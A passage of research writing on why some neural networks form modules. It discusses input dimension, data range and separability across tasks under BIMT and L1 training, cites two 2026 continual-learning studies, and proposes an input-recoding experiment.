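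This could explain some of the contrast in the table. The formula networks receive three or four independent numbers and form clear modules, whereas the digit network receives 784 pixels and has the lowest vanilla score. But input dimension does not explain the whole ranking. Two moons has only two inputs and in-context regression only three numbers, yet L1 added no modularity to either. Addition and permutations have some of the highest BIMT scores, although they start from arbitrary labels, one per number or permutation, which resemble high-dimensional inputs. However, those networks learn their own embeddings, which may turn the labels into low-dimensional inputs.

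For in-context regression, the range of the data may matter more. Dorrell and colleagues found that neurons tend to mix two variables when some combinations of their extreme values never occur. The slope in this task lies between 1 and 3, so x₁ and y₁ always have the same sign, and a large positive x₁ never appears with a large negative y₁. The formula tasks have no such gaps. The theory concerns a penalty on activity, so it may not apply to BIMT, but it gives another reason why two tasks that are both chains of steps could have such different scores.

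The dimension of a network's internal activity can matter as well as that of its inputs. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, trained recurrent networks on one task, then on a second, then retested them on the first. Some networks had a separate built-in module for each task, and others had a single group of neurons. The two designs behaved similarly when large starting weights kept the activity high-dimensional. With small starting weights, the activity used fewer dimensions, and in the modular networks, activity for the two tasks overlapped more when the tasks were similar.

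In Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, the networks with built-in modules also forgot little of the first task in any condition. The single-group networks forgot the most when the tasks were dissimilar and the starting weights were small. The paper cautions that the size of the starting weights affects the whole course of learning, not only the number of dimensions. Because the experimenters built the modules in, the results show when separation is useful, but not when it emerges.

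The effects of input dimension and separability are hard to tell apart because recoding the inputs can change both. The independent formulas make it possible to vary them separately. If each of the four inputs takes one of five values, the network could have 25 input neurons for the combinations of x₁ and x₃ and another 25 for those of x₂ and x₄. The input would have many more dimensions, but each input neuron would still affect only one output. A second version could use one input neuron for each of the 625 combinations of all four variables, so that every input neuron would affect both outputs. If the modules survived the first change but disappeared after the second, the division of input neurons between the outputs would explain the modules better than the number of input neurons.
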